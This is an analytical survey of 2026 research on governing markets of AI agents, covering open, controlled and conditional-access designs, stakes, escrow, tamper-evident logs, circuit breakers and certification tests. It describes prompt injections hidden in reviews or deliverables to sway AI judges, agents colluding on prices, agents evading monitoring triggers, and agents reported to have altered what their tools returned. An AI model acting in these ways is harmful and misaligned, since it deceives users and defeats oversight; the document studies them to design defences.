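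With *n* companies of equal size, *F* = *n*/(*n* + 1). A single company cannot credibly threaten to crowd the lower road, because that would hurt its own customers. It would keep splitting the traffic evenly, and a disobedient passenger would still arrive in about half an hour. With two companies *F* is two-thirds, which is still too low. With four it is four-fifths. A passenger who disobeys once then saves at most half an hour but loses at least three minutes on each day of retaliation, so twelve days of retaliation will deter anyone who cares enough about future journeys. More generally, the scheme works if every company controls less than a quarter of the traffic, and fails if one controls more than half or if there are only two.

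Tomašev and colleagues cite this result as a reason to coordinate agents through markets. Their summary omits the condition that no company may use a punishment that hurts every company at once. A dominant company could discipline its passengers if it were willing to jam the road against its own interests, or if its cars did not let passengers change the route. Geffner and colleagues also prove their thresholds only for this two-road network, and conjecture an extension to other networks.

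The result carries over to other markets only where restraint helps everyone and principals can overrule their agents. For example, it could apply to assistants that share a crowded booking system. That would be a reason to want several providers of assistants, but not necessarily a market that anyone can enter, since five invited companies of equal size would be enough. Retaliation can also harm customers, because sellers can use much the same strategy to keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them.

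### Where one system cannot do all the work

Some advocates expect open markets to survive even if a single model becomes extremely capable. Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, identifies three settings that favour them. The first is business between organisations that cannot pool their data because of privacy rules or conflicting interests, such as a hospital and an insurer. The second is work that depends on private, constantly changing information or on equipment in the physical world. The third is work where a provider backs its answer with a deposit that it loses if the answer is wrong, as a tax adviser might. Zhao proposes such a market, called SYLVA, and argues for the three settings in the paper's discussion but does not test them.

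The paper's experiments support the general idea less strongly than their headline numbers suggest. In one, agents built on a DeepSeek model had to settle invoices in four steps under local tax rules. SYLVA's market completed 98.3% of the invoices, ordinary matching through MCP and A2A completed 45.6%, and a single model without the local rules completed none. The specialists' advantage over the single model came from having those rules. When Zhao merged the four specialists' rules into one prompt, a single call to the same model completed 96.1% of the invoices and used 78.3% fewer tokens than the four-step chain, which completed 94.4% in that experiment.

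That makes the three settings more important, because in each of them sharing is impossible or not enough. But a hospital and an insurer that need separate agents may not need an open market, because their agents could deal with each other through a closed network that admits only licensed hospitals and insurers.

### Dealing with fraud without a gatekeeper

Advocates concede that openness makes fraud easier. Rothschild and colleagues accept that a walled garden can filter out fraudulent agents and guarantee basic quality. In Microsoft's account, Rothschild describes a trade-off between openness and the safety of a more constrained space, and says the more open future is worth fighting for. Shahidi and colleagues expect Sybil attacks to become harder to detect as agents learn to pass for people.

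Advocates of open markets first reply that gatekeepers are easy to evade. A platform can require people to log in, but a fraudster can log in and then hand over to an agent, and if the platform bans him, he can open another account. Shahidi and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood" as an alternative. The World Foundation, for example, scans people's irises so that they can prove to any website that they are unique human beings. In principle, this could stop a thief from posing as two hundred guests while leaving him anonymous, but it would require mass adoption. It would also give whoever issues the proofs some of the power that advocates want to take away from platforms.

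A lasting identity allows an agent to build a reputation. Tomašev and colleagues describe the aim as making good standing worth more than the gain from cheating. In simple terms, cheating does not pay if

*p* · (*D* + *V*) > *G*,

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of being caught, *D* is any deposit the cheat would lose, and *V* is the future business that his reputation would have brought him. The thief's fake listing brings in $300. If the chance of catching him is one in two, his deposit and reputation together must be worth more than $600 to him. A new identity that cost nothing has no reputation to lose, so either the deposit has to be large or other agents have to be wary of newcomers, and both make it harder for honest ones to start.

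Zhao tested defences of this kind in a simulation, adding 120 agents that resold other agents' work at a higher price and 12 fake accounts that colluded with each other. In a market that relied on star ratings, the original specialists' share of revenue fell to almost nothing. They kept 86.2% in SYLVA, which learns from whether paying customers accept the work instead of from ratings, and charges for every transaction so that fake deals cost money. However, the charge on fake deals in the simulation was 20% of a normal fee, while the version Zhao put on a test blockchain takes 1%, so a thief who paid himself $300 to fake a sale would lose $3.

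SYLVA settles disputes without a judge by asking at least three other agents to repeat the work. If two-thirds of them agree on a different answer, the accused agent loses part of its deposit. Zhao acknowledges that after a tax rule changes, the first specialist to learn the new rule may give the right answer and be outvoted by others still using the old one.

Advocates also rely on competition between the services that judge agents. Rothschild and colleagues expect new businesses to rank service agents using feedback from customers and their assistants. If one took bribes, users could move to another. This would work better than a single gatekeeper if users could tell good rankings from bad ones and had several to choose from, so a dominant directory would again be a problem.

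Identity and reputation do little to prevent manipulation, because the agent that causes the harm may be honest. A respected travel site might carry a stranger's review containing a prompt injection. Miller and Drexler relied on "encapsulation", meaning one program could send another a message but could not tamper with the other program's contents. They warned that without this protection programs could not trust even their own future behaviour. Agents built on language models partly lack this protection, since a message can change what they try to do.

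Another of their safeguards, "capability security", is still useful. It lets a program reach another only if it created that program, received access when it was created, or was later given access by a program that already had it. If Ben's assistant has no access to his bank account until he grants it for a particular booking, a prompt injection cannot make it send $300 to the thief before then. Ben can impose this limit himself without asking a marketplace to exclude anyone. The limit would not stop the thief's listing from persuading the assistant to recommend the wrong room.

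## The case for controlled environments, and how one would work

Ben can cap what his own assistant spends, but he can't control the other agents in the market. If they flood the hotel with requests, or if sellers' agents learn to keep prices high together, he is worse off however careful he has been. Advocates of controlled environments conclude that somebody has to govern the market as well as the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues for a boundary around agent trade. *Distributional AGI Safety*, also by Tomašev and colleagues, describes the rules and mechanisms they would put inside it.

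### Why build a boundary

Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable agent economy by default, and firms have an incentive to build one. A firm that connects its agents to ordinary payment systems gains customers straight away, while insulating its agents costs the firm money and mostly protects other people.

Speed makes this default more dangerous. An AI system can make thousands of decisions before a person has read the first. People will often be unable to intervene in time, so the safeguards have to be in place before trading starts. The authors also foresee "high-frequency negotiation". If an assistant that haggles faster gets its user a better deal, other users will want one too, and those with weaker assistants will keep getting worse deals. As a warning, the authors cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated share trading set off a sudden market collapse.

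A spending cap or a confirmation screen, which an advocate of open markets could propose instead, also slows an agent down, but only for the principal who uses it. Ben's cap doesn't slow down ten thousand other agents that react to the same price change in the same second.

Governing a market may also be easier than aligning a single very capable model. Researchers cannot yet reliably infer a model's motives from its internal workings. In a market, an operator can record who paid whom and for what, raise the cost of an activity, or close a link between two groups of agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that a network of agents could prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI.

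In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and prices fell as output rose. Both firms could earn more by quietly dividing the goods between them, so that each had a market to itself. Some pairs faced no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. For the rest, software outside the models checked the public results against published rules and imposed the listed penalties, but did not alter the firms' decisions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 with enforcement. The written ban made no reliable difference.

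This is good evidence that penalties work better than instructions. It is weaker evidence that governing a market is easier than aligning a model, because a paragraph in a prompt is a poor substitute for training. The experimenters also knew which pattern to look for and could see every result, whereas real agents may collude in ways nobody has thought to penalise. The framework paper behind the experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), points out that external rules have a practical advantage, because regulators could inspect them without access to any company's proprietary agents.

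Neither DeepMind paper recommends a sealed market, which would be useless for commerce. In one paper, Tomašev and colleagues expect permeability to vary by sector. Agents for high-risk work might start in an impermeable test environment, while agents for low-risk work might skip it. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes stricter controls. The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and an operator would define and monitor every channel across the boundary. People would check outputs before they affected real-world systems. However, any channel could leak, and a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

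### Buying a forecast inside the market

Suppose the hotel wants a forecast of next summer's bookings, and its agent finds a specialist agent that offers one for $500. On the open web, the two could deal immediately. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the specialist first needs a permanent identity, a cryptographic key with which it signs everything it does. A central directory links the key to the verified legal identity of a person or company. The link also covers any agents the specialist creates, so an investigator can trace each action to someone a victim could sue.

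Developers have begun to standardise parts of this, without the legal link. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. But anyone can create an identity there and abandon it after a fraud.

A directory of who owns every agent could also reveal a lot about what people buy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ben's assistant could prove it had enough money for a room without disclosing his budget. Someone would still need the power to identify an owner after a crime, and could misuse that power.

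The specialist next registers a role, such as "data analyst", and the market's software gives it only the permissions that go with that role. The specialist might be able to read the hotel's past bookings but not the guests' card numbers. This limits the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but the specialist could still misuse the access its job requires, for example by selling the booking figures to a rival hotel.

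For a job with serious consequences, the specialist also has to deposit a stake. It forfeits the money, either to the victim or to an insurance pool, if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Gatta and colleagues model why reputation alone may not be enough. In simplified form, cheating does not pay if

(*W* − *W*₀) + *K* + *S* > *G*,

where *W* is the future profit from the agent's present identity, *W*₀ is the future profit if it starts again under a new one, *K* is the direct cost of restarting, *S* is the stake and *G* is the gain from cheating.

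Suppose the specialist's reputation will bring in $2,000, a new identity would bring in $1,500, restarting costs $50, and the specialist could steal $900. Without a stake, the left side is only $550, so cheating pays. A stake of more than $350 would deter it. If the operator could recognise the owner and ban him permanently, *W*₀ would be zero, the left side would be $2,050, and the specialist would not need a stake. But an owner who sets up a new company for each fraud might get back in, so stakes remain useful even with legal registration.

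Stakes also have drawbacks. A better reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to steal, so the stake has to grow as the agent succeeds. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an honest agent puts into quality. Owners with little cash may be unable to compete for large jobs, even if their agents are reliable.

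To make the forecast, the specialist needs outside information such as holiday dates and flight schedules. It gets this through gateways that the operator has vetted instead of browsing the web, and software screens the material for prompt injections. The specialist can't see anything outside those gateways, so if the town announces a music festival on a website they don't cover, the forecast will miss it.

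Meanwhile the hotel's $500 sits in escrow, where neither side can take it until the job is complete. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, releases the money if the work meets the agreed terms. It can check whether the specialist stayed within its computing limit, but not whether the forecast is good. Tomašev and colleagues propose an AI judge that reads the forecast and the terms, then returns a pass or a fail. ERC-8183, another Ethereum proposal that Gatta and colleagues describe, standardises this kind of escrow and lets an evaluator decide whether to release or refund the payment.

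The specialist could attack the judge by hiding a prompt injection in the forecast, with instructions to pass it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. A more ordinary problem is that nobody can know whether a forecast of next summer is right until then. The judge would have to assess the method instead, or the contract could hold back part of the fee for a year.

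Every step goes into an append-only log. The software computes a short fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the ones before it, so altering an old entry changes all the later fingerprints and reveals the tampering. The log has to be out of the agents' reach. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which found that in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tools reported.

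### A working stake, escrow and log

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a system that combines the stake, the escrow and the log. A company that provides an agent makes a promise that a program can check, such as that its assistant will email only the people on a certain list. In one example, the company deposits a reserve of 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, enough to pay ten claims of 0.1 ether each. While the agent works, the software records each use of a tool. It sends fingerprints of the record to the user and, at intervals, to a blockchain.

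A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. If the provider misses the deadline, or the record does not match the fingerprints, the user wins. If the verifier finds no breach, the provider keeps the bond.

The system costs less than a cent per session to run and adds under 80 milliseconds to each use of a tool, but it misses many violations. Across three sets of tests, it detected 63.6% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule. This rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed two of the tests to record more information in a fixed format, including the user's consent. But 427 of the 709 rule-breaking runs came from a test of known prompt injections, for which the researchers could write very specific promises. One promise banned messages containing the exact phishing link used in the attack,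 which a provider could hardly have known in advance. On customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, the system detected 18% of the rule-breaking runs at first and 60% with more detailed records.

The improved version also raised a false alarm in 7.4% of the runs without a breach, which is a serious problem if payouts are automatic. If one session in a hundred broke a promise and every user filed a claim, 10,000 sessions would produce about 80 justified payouts and 730 unjustified ones. The bond should discourage speculative claims, but it may also discourage users who are right but unsure.

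The system cannot handle promises that call for judgment, such as a promise of a competent forecast. A provider could also deliberately break a promise in a session of its own and pay the reserve to itself before real victims could claim it. Hua and colleagues point out that the provider would lose its reputation by doing this. Gatta and colleagues' reasoning implies that this is a strong deterrent only if the provider cannot easily start again under another name.

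Other designs remain proposals. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists deposits of computing time, reputation stakes and escrow as ways to enforce spending limits on agents, but leaves the detailed design to future work. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would have separate bodies set the rules, do the work and judge the results, and illustrates this with a hypothetical international payment. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on a NetX token for stakes.

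### Slowing agents down and keeping them apart

Checks on single deals can miss trouble that builds up over thousands of them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. These could be triggered by a sudden rise in the number of transactions, or by a group of agents buying up computing power or producing new tools unusually fast. The system might begin by raising fees or limiting how often those agents could act. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity until overseers had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

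The trigger is hard to set. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated a market of seven simple agents, three of them honest, and froze any agent whose deals looked too harmful. They measured "toxicity" (the average estimated probability that an accepted deal was harmful) and welfare (the gains from trade).

| Toxicity at which an agent is frozen | Toxicity of the market | Welfare |
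|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting destroyed most of the gains from trade without making the market safer, probably because it froze honest agents too. The best setting reduced toxicity by about 8% compared with the loosest one, but it also reduced welfare by about a quarter. These results show that a badly chosen trigger can be worse than a loose one, but the numbers can't be used to choose a trigger for a real market because the agents followed fixed scripts.

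Agents that can adapt may learn to stay just below the trigger. When Aiersilan and Savitt included three agents programmed to do this, the market failed the study's safety criteria in every run. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this and would keep some triggers secret and change them, much as financial auditors do not announce what they will check. But then honest traders would not know what might get them frozen, and an operator could freeze a competitor without having to explain why.

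Safeguards can also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the market. In a simulated market where four of the eight agents were hostile, all trade stopped after an early period of exploitation. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the halt to the safety mechanisms.

Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the market into sub-markets with restricted links. For example, an agent that runs code could call an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This would make it harder for a patchwork AGI to form unnoticed. It would also slow down ordinary work, since a financial report produced by several specialist agents might have to pass through several gateways. A company could avoid the delay by giving one agent all the tools, unless the rules on roles prevented it.

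### Charges, taxes and certificates

Traders often ignore the harm they do because it falls on somebody else. Economists since Arthur Pigou have proposed charging them for it. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a shared database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches more expensive and less accurate. Suppose a near-copy costs each of 1,000 other agents a hundredth of a cent. The right fee is then ten cents, and the agent will add the entry only if it is worth more than that to the agent. Software would set the fee by comparing the new text with verified entries, so the fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and very low for a new, verifiable fact.

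The paper acknowledges that redundancy is sometimes useful. For example, a second independent report that a hotel has closed is valuable because it confirms the first. The market would therefore need a separate way of estimating value for each kind of problem, and the paper offers the fee only as an example.

Aiersilan and Savitt simulated a more general charge on harm. Total welfare fell from 262 when agents paid nothing for the expected harm from their deals to −67 when each agent paid for all of it. Toxicity stayed at 0.315 because the scripted agents paid the charge without changing their behavior. These figures overstate the loss, since both parties to a deal paid for the whole harm and the welfare total does not appear to include the money raised.

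A companion experiment combined the charge with a rule that adjusted which deals the market accepted. Toxicity fell by 34%, and welfare recovered strongly. A charge on harm can therefore help if agents or the market's own rules respond to it. Agents built on language models could respond by behaving better or by hiding the harm.

Messages that cost almost nothing cause a different kind of harm, because an agent can send a million offers or probe another agent with a million trick questions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on James Tobin's proposed tax on financial transactions. At a tenth of a cent per message, Ben's assistant could question twenty hotels for two cents, while a spammer would pay $10,000 for ten million messages. But the tax would deter nuisance better than fraud, since a thief who expected to steal $300 from one agent in every thousand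 would pay only a dollar in tax per victim.

In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation, raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72 and slightly increased toxicity. The tax applied to payments in deals between agents that could not adapt, so the result does not show whether a small fee per message would reduce spam.

Safety checks can put careful agents at a disadvantage. Suppose a well-tested agent costs $12 per job to run and a careless one costs $10. Customers who cannot tell them apart might offer both $11. The careful agent would then lose money and leave the market, a problem economists call adverse selection. A certificate would let the careful agent prove its quality and charge, say, $13. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that a marketplace could sign, an agent could store and a customer could verify.

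The customer still has to trust whoever signed the certificate. A certificate is also poor evidence about an agent that has changed since the test, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want agents to renew their certificates periodically. They also acknowledge that customers cannot always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, so they may not know how much extra a certificate is worth.

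### A separate currency

Traders could pay these fees and stakes in ordinary money, but Tomašev and colleagues see advantages in creating currencies for agents. If prices inside the market collapsed, the first losses would be in credits, and an operator could slow the exchange of credits for money while people investigated. Communities could also have their own currencies, which might keep trouble in one from spreading to the others.

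The protection depends on how freely credits can be exchanged for money. If anyone can convert them instantly and without limit, credits are effectively money. If the operator restricts conversion, traders may sell credits privately, and businesses may prefer markets that pay in money because they need it to pay their staff. The proposal draws partly on community currencies, which are local money schemes. Some theorists of these schemes recommend banning conversion entirely, which would suit neighbours who trade favours better than businesses such as hotels. Studies cited in the proposal found that such schemes have strengthened community ties but struggled to attract users.

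### Equal credits and the envy test

With a separate currency, a market could also give everyone the same amount to spend. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined an auction in which people with equal means bid for resources. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would rather have another person's goods and leftover money than their own. Tomašev and colleagues propose using such auctions to share out computing power, datasets and other things that agents need, with each person's agent bidding on their behalf.

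Suppose Anna and Ben have 100 credits each and value every leftover credit at 1. Anna values a compute slot, a period of time on a powerful computer, at 80 and a dataset at 20. Ben values the slot at 60 and the dataset at 40. The price of each item rises until one bidder drops out. Anna gets the slot for 60, when Ben stops bidding, and Ben gets the dataset for 20, when Anna stops. The table shows what each bundle is worth to them and what Ben would have if he paid 50 for the dataset.

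| Bundle | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slot and 40 credits | 120 | 100 |
| Dataset and 80 credits | 100 | 120 |
| Dataset and 50 credits | 70 | 90 |

At the first set of prices, Anna and Ben each value their own bundle at 120 and the other's at 100, so neither envies the other. But if Ben's agent is weaker and pays 50 for the dataset, his bundle is worth 90 to him. Anna's would be worth 100 to him, so he envies her.

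The test misses smaller injustices. If Ben's agent had paid 39, his bundle would have been worth 101 and the result would have passed the test, even though a better agent would have saved him 19 credits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal credits may not make up for unequal agents. Taking sealed bids and charging each winner the highest losing bid would partly fix this. Ben's agent would only need to bid 40, which is what the dataset is worth to him, and could never pay more. Anna's agent could still bid 39 to push up his price, but if it misjudged his bid, it might buy a dataset she values at 20.

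Equal credits also require a reliable count of people, because a user who could pose as ten people would receive 1,000 credits. The paper suggests proof of personhood for this. People who have no agent, or do not want one to bid for them, would need another way to have their preferences counted.

Developers have begun to build systems for such auctions. One platform, Agent Exchange, borrows from the instant auctions that sell online advertising space. Tomašev and colleagues also cite proof-of-concept studies in which auctions between pairs of agents worked well, provided the agents could foresee the consequences of giving way. A market that distributed valuable resources among users with unequal agents would be a harder test.

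### Markets with a public goal

Tomašev and colleagues would also direct some agent markets towards public goals. They draw on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around "missions". In a mission economy for agents, a university might issue credits for verified energy savings on its campus. An agent that predicted demand could earn credits and pass a share to the agents whose weather data it used. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complicated.

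Agents that closely follow a stated reward can cause harm in pursuing it. One that earned credits for using less electricity might turn off the heating in an occupied building. The paper acknowledges that missions have yet to produce results in many areas where they have been proposed. Critics say that missions impose contested goals from above, favour chosen industries and can harm aims outside the mission. Better coordination would not resolve disagreement about the goal, and could increase the damage from a bad one. The paper recommends supervised pilots on narrow problems, such as a campus energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply.

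### Standards, monitoring and regulation

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers, of which market rules are one. Tomašev and colleagues would also require each agent to resist manipulation, operate within its own sandbox and stop reliably when an authorised overseer told it to. Monitors would watch the whole network for collusion and signs of emerging general intelligence, testers would attack it to find weaknesses, and independent human overseers would have the authority to intervene. Laws would settle who was liable for harm and limit how much power any group of agents could accumulate. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, and international agreements would keep dangerous agents from moving to countries with weaker rules.

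The plan works best if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose an input filter, a transaction monitor and an AI judge each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If all three run on the same model and miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. An operator could reduce this risk by using a different developer's model for each layer, though the models may still share weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need to be developed before anyone can use them.

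## The case for conditional access

An open market has nobody to turn away dangerous agents, while the operator of a controlled market may turn away safe ones for commercial reasons. Advocates of conditional access would avoid both problems by giving a right of entry to any agent that meets published requirements. This can work only if the right of entry encourages people to build useful agents and those agents can prove that they meet the requirements.

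### A right to send an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) make the economic case, starting from accounts that people already hold. Ben may log in to a shop and buy a kettle, but it is unclear whether the shop may stop him from having an agent do it through his account. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right that would let him use an agent, within limits. Ben can withdraw the delegation at any time, and the agent acts in his name, not as a new customer, and can do only what he could do himself. The right covers only how he uses the account, so it would not allow the agent to copy the shop's database or get around its security. Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity is one of the conflicts they have in mind.

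The right is narrower than a general right to trade. If a platform refuses Ben an account, certifying his assistant will not give him access. The right also does not apply to agents that meet on the open web without accounts.

### Investing before bargaining

In Zhang and Xu's model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up tasks and preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds logins and fraud detection. Much of this investment would be useless elsewhere. The platform can therefore wait until the others have invested and then demand a large share of the gains for letting the agent in. Economists call this hold-up. A contract signed in advance could prevent it, but Zhang and Xu assume that nobody can write one that covers every redesign and new security flaw.

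If the three investments are *i*ᵤ, *i*ₐ and *i*ₚ, automation produces a surplus of

V = B · *i*ᵤ^αᵤ · *i*ₐ^αₐ · *i*ₚ^αₚ,

where *B* sets the scale and each α measures how much that party's investment matters. Because the terms multiply, each investment makes the others more valuable. Automation also causes harm, such as fraud, leaked data or overloaded servers, of

K(*i*ₐ) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁*i*ₐ).

Here ρ₀ is the harm if the provider invests nothing, and ρ₁ measures how quickly its investment reduces that harm.

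The parties divide the gains according to the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what it adds across all six orders in which the three could join. In one of those orders the provider joins the user before the platform arrives, and so adds whatever the two can achieve without the platform's cooperation. Under platform control that is nothing, because the platform can block the agent. Under user control it is

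λB · *i*ᵤ^αᵤ · *i*ₐ^αₐ,

where λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. A right to delegate therefore raises the provider's payoff by a sixth of this amount, and the user's by the same, which gives both a reason to invest more.

But the provider receives only a third of the benefit when it makes its agent less harmful, so it will spend too little on safety. The real incentive may be even weaker, because the model subtracts all the harm from the gains that the three parties share, while in practice some harm falls on people outside the bargain, such as a stranger whose data leaks.

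Certified delegation makes control depend on a published limit, K̄. If

K(*i*ₐ) ≤ K̄,

the user has control and the platform cannot refuse the agent merely because it is software. If the harm is above the limit, the platform keeps its veto.

### A simpler case

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose automation is worth 10 and costs the user and the provider 6 in advance. A platform with a veto can take half of the 10. An uncertified agent does 5 of harm to other people, and certification costs 1.

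| Rule | Do the user and provider invest? | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | No, because they would spend 6 to get 5 | 0 |
| Free right to delegate | Yes | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 |
| Certification that cuts harm to 1 | Yes | 10 − 6 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Certification that cuts harm to 4 | Yes | 10 − 6 − 1 − 4 = −1 |

In this example, certification is better than platform control only if it brings the harm below 3. The user and provider would want the certificate either way, since they gain 3 and other people bear the harm, so their support is no evidence that it protects anyone. Platform control does better than the weak certificate only because the platform's demand for half the money happens to prevent an activity that does more harm than good.

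### What the simulations add

Zhang and Xu also simulated the full model. Welfare was 8.78 under platform control, 8.99 under user control and 9.86 under certified delegation, compared with 10.90 if all three parties had invested ideally. They describe these figures as illustrations and chose the parameters instead of estimating them from a real platform. With the reported investments, the printed formulas give slightly lower welfare, about 8.6, 8.8 and 9.6, but the ranking is the same.

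Certification raised welfare by about 1 compared with platform control, but it reduced harm by only about 0.02. Nearly all the gain came from making the provider invest more. The model uses a single number for the provider's investment, so money spent on safety also makes the agent better at its job. A real certificate might require audit logs that don't improve the agent's shopping, in which case much of the gain would disappear.

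The best standard in the simulation also required more investment than the provider would have chosen. Zhang and Xu suggest that subsidies or lower access fees might be needed to persuade the provider. Certification outperformed both alternatives only when the limit on harm was between 0.022 and 0.047. A looser limit changed nothing, because agents already met it under user control, and the costs of a much stricter one exceeded its benefits.

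The right answer also varies between platforms. In a second scenario, loosely modelled on a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, user control was barely better than platform control. An agent that reads Anna's messages also reads what her friends wrote to her, and they have not agreed to that. Zhang and Xu would therefore set light requirements for comparing products and heavier ones for sending messages or moving money. An agent allowed to compare hotels would need separate permission to book one.

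The proposed certificate would require proof that the user had authorised the agent and could stop it. The agent would also have to limit how often it contacted the platform, collect only the data it needed and keep records that an investigator could check. A platform could still suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but it would have to log its reasons, and the provider could appeal.

### How much the parties already share

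What an agent has to prove to a counterparty depends on the governance they already share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, divides deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as an insurer might when several agents process its claims. The organisation knows where each agent came from and can change or stop any of them.

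Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules that they agree among themselves or that a marketplace sets. They can't inspect each other's agents, so they rely on the shared framework for identities, records and dispute resolution. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, for example, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

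In an open environment, no authority vouches for both agents. Ben's assistant must verify the other agent's claims or deal with it without trusting it. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems at first, because an attacker can behave well until the stakes are high enough.

They give an organisation that still wants to operate there two options. The first is to narrow what its agent can do, for instance by letting it answer questions from a product catalogue but not issue refunds. A malicious customer's agent could then do little damage, so the organisation would need to know little about it. The restricted agent would also be less useful, since it could not, for example, negotiate an unusual order. Many firms seem to accept that limitation. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted described customer-facing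 agents with tight limits, and the researchers could not yet tell what a more autonomous one would be used for.

The other option is polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies maintain standards and no single party runs the whole system. An agent with broad powers would look for others that had adopted the same standards, check their credentials and deal only with them. In effect, the participants would build a federated market inside an open one. This is close to conditional access, except that joining is voluntary and nobody has to admit an agent that qualifies.

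The technical standards for such credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation to issue them. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that a site's operator controls its web address, so a fraudster can get one for a fake shop. An equivalent for agents could help Ben's assistant establish whom it was dealing with, but not whether the other agent was competent or honest. It could also make Sybil attacks harder if each credential led back to a verified person.

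Credentials are also hard to withdraw. Without a central provider in touch with everyone who might rely on a credential, no one can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

### Permissions that depend on test results

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes a set of tests whose results would determine how much an agent may spend. It argues that a high score on general knowledge or programming should not give an agent access to money, because a capable model may still be easy to mislead.

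One test presents a task with its material compressed to five different lengths and checks whether the model still obeys its instructions. The model's score is its worst result. In earlier work with nine models, violations were most common at a medium length of about 27 words. Another test consists of five rounds of increasingly detailed questions, ending with invented information to see whether the model accepts it. The last test takes the model through an argument about an ethical dilemma, with conflicting considerations and made-up pressure from an institution, and measures whether the model's stated reasoning affects its decision.

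Each score qualifies the agent for a level of economic activity, from small tasks approved in advance to negotiating its own contracts, creating other agents and finally modifying itself. Every level has a spending ceiling. The agent's overall level is the lowest of the three:

level = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃),

where each *g* is the level it reached on one test. An agent that reached level 4 for obeying instructions and level 4 for rejecting invented facts, but level 1 on the ethical test, could do only level 1 work. Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another, because an attacker would aim at the weakness.

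Certificates would also lose value with age. The market would multiply each score by e^(−*rt*), where *t* is the time since the test and *r* is the rate of decay. At 10% a month, a score of 0.90 would count as about 0.67 after three months. An agent that needed 0.70 to keep its level would then have to retake the tests. The market would run surprise tests, more often at higher levels, and would cancel the certificate if the developer changed the underlying model. An agent that hired another would be liable for the other agent's mistakes, and could hire only agents certified for the job.

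The ethical test looks poorly suited to trade. A model scores zero unless it changes its position or becomes clearly less confident during the argument, even though some of the pressure is fabricated. A thief posing as a bank representative wants this same response, and an assistant that held firm would be the better one to trust with money. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 produced the best reasoning of the seven models in the original study but scored 0.468 and 0.458 out of 1, below the pass mark of 0.5. The low scores may reflect a weakness in the models or in the test.

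The claim that capability and robustness are unrelated also needs more evidence. It rests partly on finding almost no correlation between a model's size and its resistance to invented facts, but only nine models were tested, and even a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed in a sample that small. Rahul Baxi, the independent researcher who wrote the proposal, also designed the tests. He acknowledges that nobody has tried the whole system in a market.

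The proposal includes a proof that the market's overall safety never falls as the market grows, but the proof fails. It defines safety as the agents' average robustness, weighted by how much money each has at risk. If a market has one agent with a robustness of 0.9 and $100,000 at risk, and a second joins with a robustness of 0.6 and the same amount at risk, the average falls to 0.75. The proposal does show that no single agent can put more money at risk than the ceiling for its level. This is useful to anyone who deals with that agent, but the market's total losses could still grow with the number of agents.

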